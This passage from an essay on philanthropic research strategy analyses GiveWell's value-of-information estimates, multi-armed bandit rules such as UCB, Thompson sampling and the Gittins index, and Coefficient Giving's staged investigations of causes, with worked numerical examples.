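The last row discounts later years at 4%. Together the two results do as much good as $55.7 million in cash, and dividing by GiveWell's $3.8 million share gives about 15x. GiveWell repeats the calculation for bars of 8x and 12x and takes a weighted average of 14x. It then subtracts 20% for the risk that the trial's results are misleading and 10% for the chance that someone else would have paid, and adds 20% for the benefit to other funders, for a final figure of 13x.

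The calculation appears to use the 70% twice. The 20% chance that a good result changes funding already covers only the cases in which GiveWell would not have funded glasses, so a good result in those cases adds the full $34.4 million, not $10.3 million. The same error understates the value of a bad result. Correcting both doubles the trial's value, from 15x to 29x at the 10x bar.

Other assumptions could lower the estimate again. GiveWell assumes that each result would guide its funding for ten years, and says it hasn't looked into that figure in depth. Five years would cut the final 13x to 7x, below the bar. The gain of 1x per dollar is also a guess, and halving it would halve the final estimate.

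The ratings in the table don't fit GiveWell's best guess of 13x either. A 70% chance of 11x and a 30% chance of 9x average out at 10.4x. A trial can raise or lower an estimate, but nobody should expect it to lower the estimate on average.

The discrepancy is relevant to an objection in *Seeing clearly red teaming GiveWell's glasses research*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum. The critique asked why GiveWell was waiting for the trial when it could already fund the best organisations. GiveWell had said it wanted the results before putting significant money into handing out glasses, but its calculation doesn't include what people lose in the meantime.

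If a funder acts on its best guess and would otherwise spend the full $34.4 million a year on glasses, the trial can help it only through bad news. On GiveWell's figures, that benefit is worth about $80 million in cash transfers. If glasses are worth 13x, each year of waiting loses $103 million, so the wait isn't worth it. If they are worth 10.4x, a year loses only $14 million and waiting is reasonable. GiveWell's choice to hold back makes sense if it privately trusts the lower figure. If it trusts the higher one, it should hand out glasses while the trial runs, as Woods and colleagues recommend when set-up costs are small.

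### Trials that did move money

GiveWell took that course with an earlier grant in Bauchi state, Nigeria. Oral rehydration solution, a cheap mix of sugar and salts in water, prevents many deaths from diarrhoea, but most children there who need it don't get it. GiveWell's *Clinton Health Access Initiative — Oral Rehydration Solution and Zinc Distribution* describes a $6.6 million grant in September 2023 to deliver the solution and zinc tablets to every household with a child under five. Some areas received them first and the rest later, so that researchers could compare the two. GiveWell rated the deliveries alone at 17x, and the whole grant at 24x when it included the value of the trial's findings. At the 10x bar, it saw a 25% chance that the results would lead it to spend more on such programmes, a 17% chance that it would spend less, and a 58% chance of no change. It thought it could usefully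 spend about $28 million a year on them across several countries.

The trial resolves one unknown but not another, much as the cost study in Malawi would have done. GiveWell was unsure how many more children would use the solution and how many deaths that would prevent. Varying either one across its plausible range moved the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness from 10x to about 20x. GiveWell decided to measure only use, because a trial large enough to detect deaths would have been very expensive and it doubted that the result would sway other donors.

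Extensions and delays have since raised the total to $8.1 million. In 2023 GiveWell estimated a 72% chance that it would conclude the programme exceeded 10x in Bauchi and, if it did, an 80% chance that it would fund the programme in other Nigerian states by June 2026. The first results were promising. Distributors reached about 80% of households with young children, and more children used the solution. In March 2026 GiveWell was still considering whether to fund the programme at scale.

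Brown's *How does research affect philanthropy?* describes two older trials that did change what GiveWell funded. GiveWell spent $4 million on a trial of New Incentives, which pays Nigerian families to have their children vaccinated. The effect on full vaccination was 1.7 times GiveWell's earlier best guess, and more than $100 million in grants followed. GiveWell also put $250,000 towards a trial of No Lean Season, which encouraged poor rural workers to migrate for work between harvests. The trial found no effect on migration in one year, and in the next it found a smaller effect than earlier trials had. The programme's estimated cost-effectiveness roughly halved, and GiveWell dropped plans that would probably have sent it $5 million a year. Brown picked these cases as illustrations, so they can't show how often a trial changes funding, but they do show that a disappointing result from a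 small study can be worth many times what the study cost.

GiveWell funded some distribution of oral rehydration solution before the Bauchi results came in. GiveWell's *New Incentives — Oral Rehydration Solution and Zinc Distribution* records that in October 2024 it committed $4.8 million for New Incentives to hand out the solution and zinc at vaccination visits in eight Nigerian states. New Incentives already had staff at those visits, and GiveWell estimated the programme's cost-effectiveness at between 20x and 45x, so far above its funding bar that even a disappointing trial might not have changed the decision.

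## A funder with ten programmes to choose from

Next year GiveWell will again decide about eyeglasses and everything else it might fund, and each year's results can guide the next year's grants. Statisticians model repeated choices like these as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces a row of machines, or arms, with different payout rates that she doesn't know. In each round she pulls one arm, sees what it pays, and learns nothing about the others. For a funder, the arms are programmes and a pull is a round of grants.

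Regret is the gap between the successes a funder gets and the successes she would have got by choosing the best programme every time. Suppose the best programme succeeds 60% of the time, and in 30 of her 100 rounds she chooses one that succeeds 50% of the time instead. Her expected regret is 30 × 0.1 = 3 successes. She can't calculate this as she goes, because she doesn't know the true success rates, but mathematicians can use it to compare rules for choosing. Kasy and Sautmann (2020), in *Adaptive treatment assignment in experiments for policy choice*, cite a 1985 proof that even under the best rules, total regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it keeps rising but ever more slowly.

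### Four rules

The simplest rule is to explore a fixed share of the time. For example, the funder might back the programme with the best record in nine rounds out of ten and pick one at random in the tenth. The nine inferior programmes will then go on getting about 9% of the rounds between them for ever, including any that have already failed a hundred times, so regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

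The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) gives each programme a score, which is its average result so far plus a bonus that is larger for less-tested programmes. A common version of the bonus is √(2 ln N / n), where N is the number of rounds so far and n is the number spent on that programme. An untried programme has an infinite score, so the funder starts by trying each one once. Suppose that after 100 rounds one programme has succeeded in 60% of its 80 rounds and another in 50% of its 20. Their scores are 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94 and 0.50 + 0.68 = 1.18, so she funds the second, despite its lower success rate. Its bonus shrinks as she tests it more, and if its results stay poor, she goes back to the first.

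Under Thompson sampling, the funder draws one success rate at random from her posterior for each programme and backs the programme with the highest draw. Her chance of backing a programme therefore equals the probability she assigns to it being the best. She gradually stops backing programmes with poor records, but a programme she knows little about still gets a high draw now and then.

The Gittins index comes from the mathematician John Gittins. To find a programme's index, the funder imagines that her only alternative is a programme with a known success rate, and that she can switch to it permanently at any time. The index is the known rate at which she would be indifferent between switching now and giving the uncertain programme at least one more round. She calculates the index for each programme separately and backs the programme with the highest one.

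Gittins proved that no rule does better in expectation if the rounds go on for ever and the funder discounts each one by the same factor relative to the one before. He also assumed that she backs one programme at a time and sees the result, that a result tells her nothing about other programmes, and that programmes don't change while she isn't funding them. If there is a fixed last round, no index is exactly optimal, though some come close.

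### One trial of an untried programme

Suppose a funder is choosing between two programmes. She knows that the first succeeds half the time. Nobody has tried the second, and she thinks every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely, as with Askell's untested coin. After s successes in n trials of the second programme, she will estimate its success rate as (s + 1)/(n + 2).

Both programmes offer 0.5 expected successes in the first round, so trying the new one doesn't lower her expected successes in that round. If it succeeds, her estimate of its success rate rises to 2/3 and she stays with it. If it fails, her estimate falls to 1/3 and she goes back to the known programme. Each later round then averages 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.583 successes, a gain of about 0.083. Learning the new programme's exact rate would add 0.125 per round, so a single trial provides two-thirds of the value of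 perfect information.

If the known programme is better than that, the trial has a cost.

| Known programme's success rate | Expected successes lost by trying the new one | Gain per later round | Later rounds needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.083 | None |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.033 | 3 |
| 70% | 0.217 | 0.017 | 13 |

At 70%, one success isn't enough to change the funder's mind, because it raises her estimate only to 67%. In the last row, she tries the new programme a second time after a success and keeps it only if it succeeds again.

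If a funder values a success next round at 95% of one now (a discount factor of 0.95), the new programme's Gittins index is about 0.76, so she should try it before a programme she knows works three times in four. The index is this high because she can leave a bad programme quickly and stay with a good one for a long time. Even if she simply dropped the new programme at its first failure, she would average 0.72 successes per discounted round while she used it.

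### A simulated charity funder

A charity funder, unlike a gambler at a slot machine, usually has to pay someone to find out what her money achieved. *The Funder's Meta-Problem* (Naguib, 2023) simulates this situation with ten programmes, 15 rounds and a discount factor of 0.95. All the programmes cost the same, and each serves its own population. A programme's effect has a fixed average but varies from round to round, so a single evaluation can take place in an unusually good or bad round. The funder begins with one observation of each programme. In every round she funds one programme and evaluates one, which need not be the same, and she learns how much good her grant did only through evaluations.

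Naguib compared several ways of deciding what to evaluate. The funder could rely on her initial observations without evaluating anything again, evaluate a programme at random, or evaluate the one with the second-highest estimated benefit. The most elaborate option was a planning algorithm that ran 1,000 iterations in each round to explore how later evaluations might turn out.

The planner and the second-best rule did best, and about equally well, although the rule is simple enough to apply by hand. After four rounds, both had produced over 20% more total benefit than never re-evaluating, and after seven rounds over 30% more. The second-best rule did about as well as the planner only when the funder combined all her evidence into a posterior. In another version, she counted a programme's effect as zero unless it was statistically significant at the 10% level. After five rounds, the best policies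 had produced about 20% more total benefit than that version.

The simulation treats evaluations as free, so the gains don't account for their cost. If the good a grant does is proportional to its size, a 30% gain would justify spending up to 23% of the budget on evaluation. Naguib also tried only one set of assumptions about how much programmes differ and how much they vary over time. If the programmes hardly differed, the funder would gain little from evaluation.

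### What to study while funding something else

Naguib's funder never has to give up a good grant to learn, so she always funds whatever looks best and only has to decide what to study. *Disentangling Exploration from Exploitation* (Lizzeri, Shmaya and Yariv, 2024) works out the theory of this problem for two projects, each either good or worthless. It mentions charitable giving as a case where donors learn little from the payoffs themselves.

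Suppose Programme A has a 60% chance of working and would then do 10 units of good a year, while B has a 30% chance and would do 15. A is worth 6 units in expectation and B is worth 4.5, so the funder backs A. Finding out whether A works helps only if it doesn't, because she then switches to B and gains 4.5. That information is worth 0.4 × 4.5 = 1.8 units a year. Finding out whether B works helps only if it does, because she then switches to B and gains 15 − 6 = 9. That information is worth 0.3 × 9 = 2.7 units a year. If both studies take equally long, she should study B.

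This is Naguib's second-best rule, but it doesn't always hold. If B would do only 8 units of good when it works, studying B is worth 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and studying A is worth 0.4 × 2.4 = 0.96, so she should study A, the programme she is already funding. In general, it is better to study the runner-up when it might turn out to be far better than the leader, and the leader when the main danger is that it doesn't work.

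Lizzeri and colleagues also prove that no index like the Gittins index can determine which programme to study. Take three programmes. X has a 10% chance of doing 30 units of good, Y has a 90% chance of doing 10, and Z has a 50% chance of doing 8, but studies of Z give answers twice as fast. The funder should study X if she is choosing between X and Y. She should study Y if she is choosing between Y and Z, because even if she learned that Z works, she would still expect Y to do more good. But she should study Z if she is choosing between X and Z. Giving each programme its own score could not produce all three choices, so she has to compare programmes with each other.

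Being able to study a programme without funding it also changes what she should fund. Suppose a safe programme does R_L = 10 units of good a year, and a risky one does R_H = 15 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. A funder who can study the risky programme separately should fund it only when its chance of working is above 10/15, or 67%. If funding it is the only way to learn, the threshold is

r R_L / [(r + λ) R_H − λ R_L]

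where r is her yearly discount rate and λ is the yearly rate at which conclusive news arrives. With r at 5% and news taking two years on average (λ = 0.5), the threshold falls to 15%. Funding a long shot for the sake of what it will teach can therefore make sense, but the argument is much weaker if a separate study would teach the same thing.

### Experiments that end in one choice

A government testing several versions of a programme usually can't experiment for ever, so it runs a trial and then adopts one version for everybody. Kasy and Sautmann designed a method for this case to minimize policy regret, which is how far the chosen version falls short of the best one. They don't count outcomes for people in the trial as part of this regret, because those people are few compared with the population the policy will reach.

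Thompson sampling is a poor fit for this aim. Once one version looks clearly best, nearly everyone in the trial gets it, and the experimenter learns little more about its close rivals. Kasy and Sautmann's alternative, exploration sampling, runs in waves. Before each wave, the experimenter calculates the probability p that each version is the best. She then gives each version a share of the participants proportional to p(1 − p), so no version gets more than half of them. If the probabilities are 80%, 15% and 5%, the shares are 48%, 38% and 14%.

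They simulated the method using results from three published field experiments on the price of water disinfectant in Zambia, incentives for seasonal migration in Bangladesh, and the price of malaria tablets. The table shows how often each design would have picked the best version in a trial with ten waves.

| | Equal groups | Thompson sampling | Exploration sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water disinfectant | 93.3% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
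| Migration incentives | 74.9% | 80.1% | 82.0% |
| Malaria tablets | 52.9% | 58.9% | 59.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from adapting at all, and exploration sampling adds only a little to Thompson sampling. With equal groups, the experimenter picks the wrong malaria policy nearly half the time, but this lowers the success rate by only 0.85 percentage points on average because the best policies are so similar. Exploration sampling leads to a better final choice than Thompson sampling, but participants do worse during the trial. In the disinfectant trial, their success rate is on average 7 percentage points below the best version's under exploration sampling, 4 points below under Thompson sampling and 18 points below with equal groups.

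Kasy and Sautmann then used the method in India with Precision Agriculture for Development, a charity that gives farmers advice by phone. The charity wanted to know which of six ways of calling rice farmers would get the most people to answer five questions. It tried them on 10,000 phone numbers in 17 waves. A 10 a.m. call with a text message an hour earlier did best, with a 19.3% success rate and a 75% chance of being the best of the six. Nearly 40% of the numbers received this call, and under 4% received the least successful kind. Overall, 18.04% of the calls succeeded. With groups of equal size, an estimated 17.15% would have succeeded, or about 89 fewer calls.

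The paper also claimed, as its main theorem, that no rule that gives half the participants to the best version in the long run can reduce policy regret faster than its method. Ariu, Kato and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Choice and Best Arm Identification*, showed with a counterexample that this is false. They proved a corrected version for a different measure, which weights each version's shortfall by the posterior probability that it is the best. The simulations and the Indian results don't depend on the theorem, so the practical case for the method is still good.

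### Laboratories that took long shots

From 2000 to 2015 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran a $1.3 billion programme in which laboratories tried to work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins. Each protein was a separate project, and each attempt either produced a publishable structure or failed. In *Exploit or Explore?*, Zhuo used records of 961,260 attempts on 335,553 proteins to study how the laboratories, mainly the four largest, balanced safe projects against exploratory ones. About 98% of attempts failed.

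On 30 May 2009, for example, one laboratory passed over a medically important human protein. Eight attempts on it had failed, but in Zhuo's reconstruction of the laboratory's forecasts, the next attempt had a 6.9% chance of success. The laboratory instead tried an unfamiliar bacterial protein, whose forecast chance was 0.12%, and succeeded.

Zhuo found that a UCB rule fitted the laboratories' choices better than the alternatives, once it included a penalty for projects they had not worked on for a long time. She then simulated what the laboratories would have produced from 2005 onwards under other rules. The table gives the combined results for all four.

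| Rule | Structures | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the attempt with the best expected payoff | −51% | −57% |
| Gittins index | −43% | −54% |
| Thompson sampling | −32% | −29% |
| Try each project once, then keep to the most promising | −14% | −21% |

The Gittins index does badly here because the problem breaks its assumptions. The laboratories made many attempts a day, results on one protein were informative about similar ones, and the odds of success changed as the science progressed. Thompson sampling probably did badly because its priors were poor. The forecasts came from a narrow range of earlier projects, and if they wrongly gave an unfamiliar protein almost no chance, the rule would hardly ever select it and so would never correct the mistake. Trying everything once avoids that problem, but when 98% of attempts fail, a single failure provides very little information.

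The comparison probably makes the laboratories look better than they should. Zhuo fitted the UCB rule's settings to their actual decisions, which nobody could have done in advance, and simulated only proteins that they attempted. The large gap between exploring and not exploring is easier to believe than the exact ranking of the rules.

Zhuo also estimated what the NIH gained by paying for information. For the first five years, a pilot phase, the NIH set no production targets so that the laboratories could experiment. Skipping the pilot would have saved 17% of the money but cut the number of structures by 23%. Part of this loss would have come after the pilot, with output from 2005 onwards falling by 13%. Collecting and analysing data on every attempt cost $40 million, or 3% of the funding. Without these data, the laboratories would have produced 7% fewer structures.

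### From slot machines to causes

The four laboratories each made about 35 attempts a day. A funder comparing causes may get one informative result every few years, and its staff and strategy may have changed by then. There is little reason to expect rules that work well over thousands of rounds to work well over five. The small calculations suit such a funder better because they depend on how many later decisions a result could improve, which the funder can estimate honestly even if the number is three.

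**Payoffs that nobody sees.** A UCB bonus shrinks each time the gambler pulls an arm, because she sees what each pull pays. A funder who counted each grant as a pull would treat a cause as well tested after ten grants, even if nobody had measured their results. She should count evaluations instead. The advice to study whatever could change the decision still holds, since Naguib and Lizzeri et al. both assume that the funder never sees her payoffs. But they also assume that studies reveal something about the payoffs, which is doubtful for work meant to prevent a catastrophe.

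**Neglected options.** The bandit rules seem to favour neglected causes, because an untried arm gets a large bonus. The right size for that bonus depends on the funder's prior. Suppose the known programme succeeds half the time and the funder expects a neglected one to succeed 10% of the time. She may think its true rate is probably near 10%, with little chance of anything above 50%. Under one such prior, she would need to see nine successes in a row to prefer it, and the chance of that is 1 in 48,620. Or she may think there is a 10% chance it always works and a 90% chance it never does. One trial then loses her 0.4 expected successes and gains her 0.05 in each later round, so it breaks even after eight later rounds. A neglected programme is worth trying only if there is a real chance that it is much better than the funder's present choice, and a way to find out.

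Neglected causes that give results slowly can also go unstudied because funders change. Lizzeri and colleagues show that one long-lived funder who can study projects without funding them will eventually settle on the best, but a succession of short-lived funders may not. Each may prefer to study the project that will give an answer during her own time in charge, so nobody ever studies the slow one. A foundation whose programme officers stay for three years could have the same problem, unless someone takes responsibility for questions that take ten years to answer.

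**Options that change.** The Gittins index is no longer optimal when payoffs change independently of the funder's choices. Zhuo cites work showing that UCB-like rules can still come close to the best achievable result for certain kinds of change, such as sudden jumps. The fixed-share rule also looks better when payoffs change. It wastes rounds on failed programmes if nothing changes, but those rounds will eventually reveal whether one of them has improved. A funder whose options change should therefore give less weight to older evidence and never stop exploring completely.

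New programmes cause a different problem, and Naguib leaves them out, along with programmes that close. The usual UCB rule gives an untried programme an infinite score. If one new programme appeared every year, a funder who followed the rule literally would try each new one and never return to any that had worked. Zhuo's version gives untried projects a large but finite bonus, so a strong record can outweigh novelty.

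Trying a new programme is worth less if the funder can't go back to the old one. A gambler who pulls a bad arm loses one round and can then return to a better arm. In the example with the 50% programme, the whole gain of 0.083 depends on being able to return to the known programme after a failure. Without that option, the expected number of successes in each later round would be 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.5, and the trial would gain her nothing. Programmes may lose their staff and close once a funder leaves, so she may need to keep paying the known programme something while she tries the new one.

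A trial can also do lasting damage. A clumsy campaign, for instance, might turn a government against a whole cause. Suppose trying the new programme might reduce the successes in all later rounds to zero. If the chance of this is above 1 in 7, the trial isn't worth running however many rounds remain, because (1 − 1/7) × 0.583 is only 0.5. A longer future normally strengthens the case for exploring, but here it increases the possible loss just as fast. The funder can still explore by safer means, such as desk research or watching someone else's reversible pilot.

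Economists who study strategic experimentation look at groups of decision-makers who can learn from each other's trials. A funder who explores bears the whole loss herself, while everyone shares the information. Suppose the known programme succeeds 60% of the time, so a trial of the new one loses 0.1 successes on average and gains each funder 0.033 in each later round. If five funders each have two rounds left, the trial would gain them 0.33 successes in total. But the funder who ran it would get back only 0.067, less than the 0.1 she gave up, so no funder who counts only her own results will run it.

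With five rounds left, each would make the trial if she were alone, for a net gain of 0.067. If someone else goes first, she gains 0.167, because she gives up nothing for the trial. Each may therefore wait, and each loses 0.033 for every round they all wait.

The loss can be large. In the earlier example with a safe and a risky programme, a lone funder who can learn only by funding gives up on the risky one when its chance of working falls below 15%. Ten funders who shared their results and counted each other's gains would learn ten times as fast, and would keep funding it until the chance fell below 2%.

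NBER's *Collaborative Research*, a summary of the research project behind Lizzeri and colleagues' paper, reports that experimentation in teams becomes efficient when exploring is separate from exploiting. In their model, a funder who studies one project gives up only the chance to study another, so it saves nothing by leaving the work to others. Charitable funders have to pay for their trials, so they are again tempted to wait for others to run them.

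Funders who share goals have less reason to free-ride than firms do, because they also count someone else's better grant as a success. A funder who values a trial less because someone else might pay for it should also count the trial's benefit to other funders, as GiveWell did with the eyeglasses trial. If every funder made only the first adjustment, worthwhile trials could go unfunded. Even funders who make both can each wait because they expect another to act soon, so they need to tell each other what they plan to test. The NIH avoided much of the problem by paying for the laboratories' attempts itself and requiring them to share their results, including failures.

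## Coefficient Giving's staged investigations of causes

Funders can't run trials in every cause, and even looking into a cause takes staff time, so they first have to decide which causes to look into. Coefficient Giving has investigated causes in stages since 2012, spending a little time on many and much more on those that still seem promising. It began as GiveWell Labs, a joint project of GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and later became Coefficient Giving.

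Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes the choice of causes as a philanthropist's most important decision. The organization looks for causes that are important, neglected and tractable, meaning that the problem is large, other funders give it little, and more money would help. Tuberculosis, for example, is neglected relative to cancer, which kills about eight times as many people but receives about a hundred times as much research funding.

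### Why the cause is the unit

GiveWell originally looked for the best charities, and GiveWell Labs set out to find the best projects. The Labs staff found that their opinion of a project in an unfamiliar field changed rapidly with each new fact. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, explained in *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs* (2013) why they switched from projects to causes. He defined a cause roughly as a set of problems whose specialists deal with one another and need overlapping knowledge. Learning about a cause once helps a funder judge many projects in it.

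Experts also found questions about causes easier to answer. Open Philanthropy recalls that when staff asked for the best giving opportunity of any kind, people often replied that the question was too broad. It was more useful to ask what someone would do as a funder trying to solve a particular problem.

### What happens at each stage

A shallow investigation covers what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who is already working on it. A medium investigation is meant to establish whether the cause offers enough good grants to justify hiring someone to run a programme. The table compares the 2013 plans with the process described in *Lead Researcher* (2022), an Open Philanthropy job advertisement.

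| | Shallow | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Time planned in 2013 | About 20 hours | About 3 months |
| Time in 2022 | About 3 weeks | Up to a few months |
| Experts interviewed in 2022 | 3 to 5 | 10 to 20 |
| Reading in 2022 | A handful of key papers or reports | A deeper review, sometimes with a fresh analysis of an important study |

At 20 hours each, 100 shallow investigations would take one person about a year. At three weeks each, they would take nearly six.

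The original plan also had a deep stage, meant to lead to major grants. Karnofsky (2013), in *Deep Investigations of New Causes*, said that this stage needed a full-time specialist for each cause, and GiveWell Labs had none. He suggested learning by spending instead, through consultants, working groups and exploratory grants of around $100,000 that would get much less vetting than usual. He expected many of these projects to teach the staff little, and reserved the right to stop following them up.

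Fifty such projects would cost $5 million, which Karnofsky put at a fraction of a percent of what Good Ventures expected to give away over its lifetime. They would pay for themselves if they made the rest of that giving even 1% more effective. Staff time was scarcer than money, so it made sense to learn by making grants rather than spend hours vetting them.

By 2022 the last step was a search for a programme officer, the specialist who chooses a programme's grants. The cause prioritization team decides after each stage which causes go forward. Even after a cause passes, Coefficient Giving sometimes waits to enter the area until it finds the right person. It then commits money for several years, which helps to attract staff and lets grantees plan. Open Philanthropy's *Key Questions about Philanthropy, Part 2* warns that a funder can lose a lot by later changing its mind about a cause.

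Coefficient Giving says it has investigated hundreds of causes, from traffic safety to geomagnetic storms. It doesn't say how many passed each stage, but few have become programmes. Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports that the organisation hired grantmakers in two further areas in 2022, against a target of three. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) counts five new programme areas over two years.

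The staff have fallen short of bigger targets. In *Progress in 2014 and Plans for 2015*, Karnofsky (2015) wrote that he had hoped to commit $5–30 million a year to each of one to three causes in US policy and one to three in global catastrophic risks. The team decided instead to keep a longer list of priorities and wait for a strong grant opportunity or hire in any of them. It made even less progress in science, where the researchers it most wanted to interview were often reluctant to talk or to be candid about what deserved funding.

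### Weitzman's rule

A team with a long list has to decide what to investigate first. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman solved a version of this problem, which he named after Pandora's box. Each option is a closed box with an uncertain value x, and opening it costs c. The searcher can open as many boxes as she likes but keeps the contents of only one. For each box she calculates a reservation value z from

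c = E[ max(x − z, 0) ]

A box's z is the fallback value at which the searcher would be indifferent between paying to open the box and keeping what she has. She opens the boxes in order of z, highest first, and stops when the best thing she has found is worth more than the z of every box still closed. The rule is closely related to the Gittins index and, like it, assumes that one box reveals nothing about another.

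Suppose a funder can investigate two causes for 0.1 units each, with cost and benefit in the same units. A long shot has a 10% chance of being worth 5 and is otherwise worth 0.5, an average of 0.95. A steady cause is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or 2.5, an average of 2. Their reservation values are

Long shot: 0.1 = 0.1 × (5 − z), so z = 4

Steady cause: 0.1 = 0.5 × (2.5 − z), so z = 2.3

She should investigate the long shot first, though its average is less than half that of the steady cause. If it turns out to be worth 5, she stops. Otherwise she investigates the steady cause and funds that. After paying for the research, she can expect 2.11 units. Investigating the steady cause first and then the long shot gives 2.10, because she always pays for both. The order hardly matters here, but she would do much worse to investigate only the steady cause, which gives 1.90.

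Weitzman's searcher cannot take a box without opening it. If the funder could back the steady cause without investigating it, she should do so whenever the long shot disappoints, because nothing she could learn about the steady cause would make her prefer something worth 0.5. Her expected result would then rise to 2.20. But a funder can rarely enter a new cause without investigating it, since she needs to know the field to find good grants.

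Coefficient Giving can also fall back on giving more to GiveWell's recommended charities, which needs no new investigation. A better fallback makes fewer causes worth investigating. If the funder in the example already had a fallback worth 2.4, the steady cause could improve on it by only 0.1, and only half the time. The expected gain would be 0.05, less than the 0.1 that the research costs. The long shot would still offer an expected gain of 0.26.

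Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell’s Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* describes a scale on which a grant scores 1x if each dollar does as much good as giving a dollar to an average American. Cash for very poor households scores about 100x, and Open Philanthropy first used that as its minimum. GiveWell then kept finding charities that seemed 5 to 15 times better than cash and needed more money, so the minimum rose to about 1,000x. A cause likely to score between 200x and 500x was worth investigating under the old minimum but is not under the new one. A cause with a small chance of scoring 10,000x may still be worth investigating.

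### Room for money

A funder who can back many causes also has to consider how much money each could use. Suppose a medium investigation takes two months, which costs about $30,000 in pay at the $181,409 a year that Open Philanthropy offered its lead researcher in 2022. If a cause could absorb $10 million a year for five years, and has a 5% chance of being 20% better than the funder's other grants, the investigation is worth 0.05 × $50 million × 0.2 = $500,000. If the cause could absorb only $200,000 a year, the investigation is worth $10,000, which is less than the researcher's pay, so the funder should skip it. A small donor who already knew the field might still find the cause an excellent place to give.

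The argument is stronger when funders give more to causes that turn out better. Let μ be the present estimate of a cause's effectiveness and σ the standard deviation of the change further research would make to that estimate. If a funder gives in proportion to effectiveness, the good she does is proportional to the square of effectiveness. The expected good is μ² without the research and μ² + σ² with it, so the research is worth σ². That is 1 unit for a familiar cause with μ = 10 and σ = 1, and 25 units for an obscure cause with μ = 6 and σ = 5. On present knowledge, she should give more money to the familiar cause and more research time to the obscure one.

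The weak point is σ, which is close to zero if three months of interviews would leave the funder as unsure as before. Giving in strict proportion is also only a convenient assumption, because a very effective cause may have few organisations able to spend the money.

### Lead exposure and macroeconomic policy

Lead poisoning did well on all three of Coefficient Giving's criteria. It kills more than 1.5 million people a year, yet philanthropists were spending only $10–15 million a year on it. Malaria and tuberculosis, which do comparable harm, received about a hundred times as much. There were also signs that governments could reduce exposure. After a 2019 study found high levels of lead in turmeric in Bangladesh, the local authorities acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by about 30%. This one success is encouraging, but other countries may have other sources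 of lead and less willing authorities.

Open Philanthropy began funding work on lead exposure before it had completed its definitive analysis of the costs and benefits of prevention, according to *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen, 2024). In 2021, on GiveWell's advice, it granted $8 million to Pure Earth, a charity that works on pollution, and $1.2 million to the Center for Global Development, a think tank. In 2023, it announced a public health policy programme covering lead, alcohol and suicide prevention. The Lead Exposure Action Fund followed in 2024 and spent $42 million in its first year, more than four times the total of the two 2021 grants.

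By contrast, Open Philanthropy scaled back its work on macroeconomic stabilization policy, which tries to limit the damage from recessions. It had chosen this as one of four US policy causes in 2014–15, largely because it was neglected. Karnofsky and Berger report in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022* that they decided to wind down the US grants after the economy recovered rapidly from its latest recession. They gave some grantees a final grant and expected to continue a smaller effort in Europe. A longer investigation in 2014 would not have prevented this change, because it could not have foreseen the recovery.

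More research at the start might have helped with immigration, another of the four causes. Karnofsky and Berger admit they never had a clear theory of how to win political support for much higher immigration. A shallow investigation covers what anyone could do about the problem, so that gap should have been visible early. But they had picked the four partly to gain experience, and chose immigration for its importance. By 2022 the political climate looked even worse, and they planned only occasional grants.

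Coefficient Giving's review of land use reform, which aims to let people build more homes, pointed to returns well above the bar, though it was still awaiting an outside check. The organization now cites the housing movement's later victories in New York and California as a reason to give less weight to tractability, which it finds hard to judge several years ahead. Those victories are limited evidence for that view, because immigration reform also looked difficult at the start and did not progress.

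### Good causes lost at the first look

A quick first look saves time on bad causes but can also reject good ones. If the funder's fallback is worth 2, fully investigating the earlier long shot at once costs 0.1 and gains 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on average, a net gain of 0.2. The funder could instead start with a shallow investigation, which costs 0.02 and weeds out half of the bad cases, and then, if the cause passes, run a medium one, which costs 0.08 and settles the question. If the shallow stage never rejects a good cause, the net gain rises to 0.236. If it rejects more than about 12% of good causes, the funder would do better to investigate fully from the start.

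A team with more causes than time can accept a higher error rate. Suppose it has many such long shots to investigate and can fund every good one it finds. Screening lets the team get through more of them, so it will find more good causes in the same number of hours as long as the shallow stage wrongly rejects fewer than about 39% of the good ones. Open Philanthropy was probably closer to this situation, since it described research management as a bottleneck in 2022.

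Nobody knows what share of good causes Coefficient Giving's shallow stage wrongly rejects. Those causes may never be looked at again, whereas the next stage catches weak causes that pass by mistake. Coefficient Giving could send a few rejected causes on for medium investigation, but a small sample would show little. If 3 of 75 rejected causes were really good, a random sample of 5 would include at least one of them only 19% of the time.

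There is some evidence that early impressions are unreliable. In October 2014, Open Philanthropy was investigating biosecurity and geoengineering fairly deeply and AI risk more lightly. AI risk later became one of its main areas, while geoengineering did not. The lighter investigation did no lasting harm because AI risk stayed on the list, but rejecting it outright at that point might have done a great deal of harm.

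The order of investigation can also depend on what the staff already know. Karnofsky wrote in 2013 that GiveWell Labs had considered its background knowledge when choosing what to study. Its first deeper investigation covered research on how to improve research, a field its staff knew well. Starting with familiar fields saves time but puts unfamiliar causes at a disadvantage unrelated to their merits. Karnofsky expected background knowledge to matter less as the staff gained experience.

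### Why the winner disappoints

The causes that remain are subject to the optimizer's curse, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. A cause usually tops a ranking partly because it is good and partly because someone overestimated it.

If ten causes are each worth exactly 10 units, and the errors in their estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, the highest estimate will be about 14.6 on average. With 100 causes it will be about 17.5, so the overestimate grows with the number of causes. A funder with a well-tested fallback worth 12 will usually abandon it for a cause worth 10.

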